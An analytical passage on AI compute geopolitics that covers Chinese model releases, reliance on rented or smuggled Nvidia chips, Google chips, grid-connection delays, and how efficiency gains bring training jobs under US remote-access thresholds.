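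The success of Chinese models is weaker evidence of independence from American hardware than it looks. In the sample that Akimitsu uses, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in 2025 and American ones released 68. But Chinese companies can catch up in models by using rented and smuggled Nvidia chips.

Developers and cloud companies in the United States have a different substitute in Google's chips. These reduce Nvidia's leverage over these buyers, but do much less to reduce the US government's leverage over foreign customers, since Google is also an American company. Google depends on the same packaging and memory suppliers as Nvidia, and three companies hold 74 percent of the market for chip design software.

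Electricity may become a tighter limit than chips in some places. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. A data centre that cannot get enough power has little use for extra chips, so the officials or utilities that control grid connections gain influence. But a power shortage also makes the most efficient chips more valuable, which helps their makers.

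More efficient models reduce the number of chips a buyer needs. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and cannot get more. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, the developer can match the leader's present performance in about two years. If its compute could also grow fourfold a year, it would need only about 11 months. But the leader can use the same improvements, so it will probably have moved ahead by then.

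A buyer that wants to do one fixed task has less need to keep up with the leader. At the same rate of improvement, a training job that needs 2,000 H100s today would need about 220 in two years. The American rule on remote access begins to apply at roughly 760 H100s, so a restricted company could then rent enough for the job without its supplier needing a licence.
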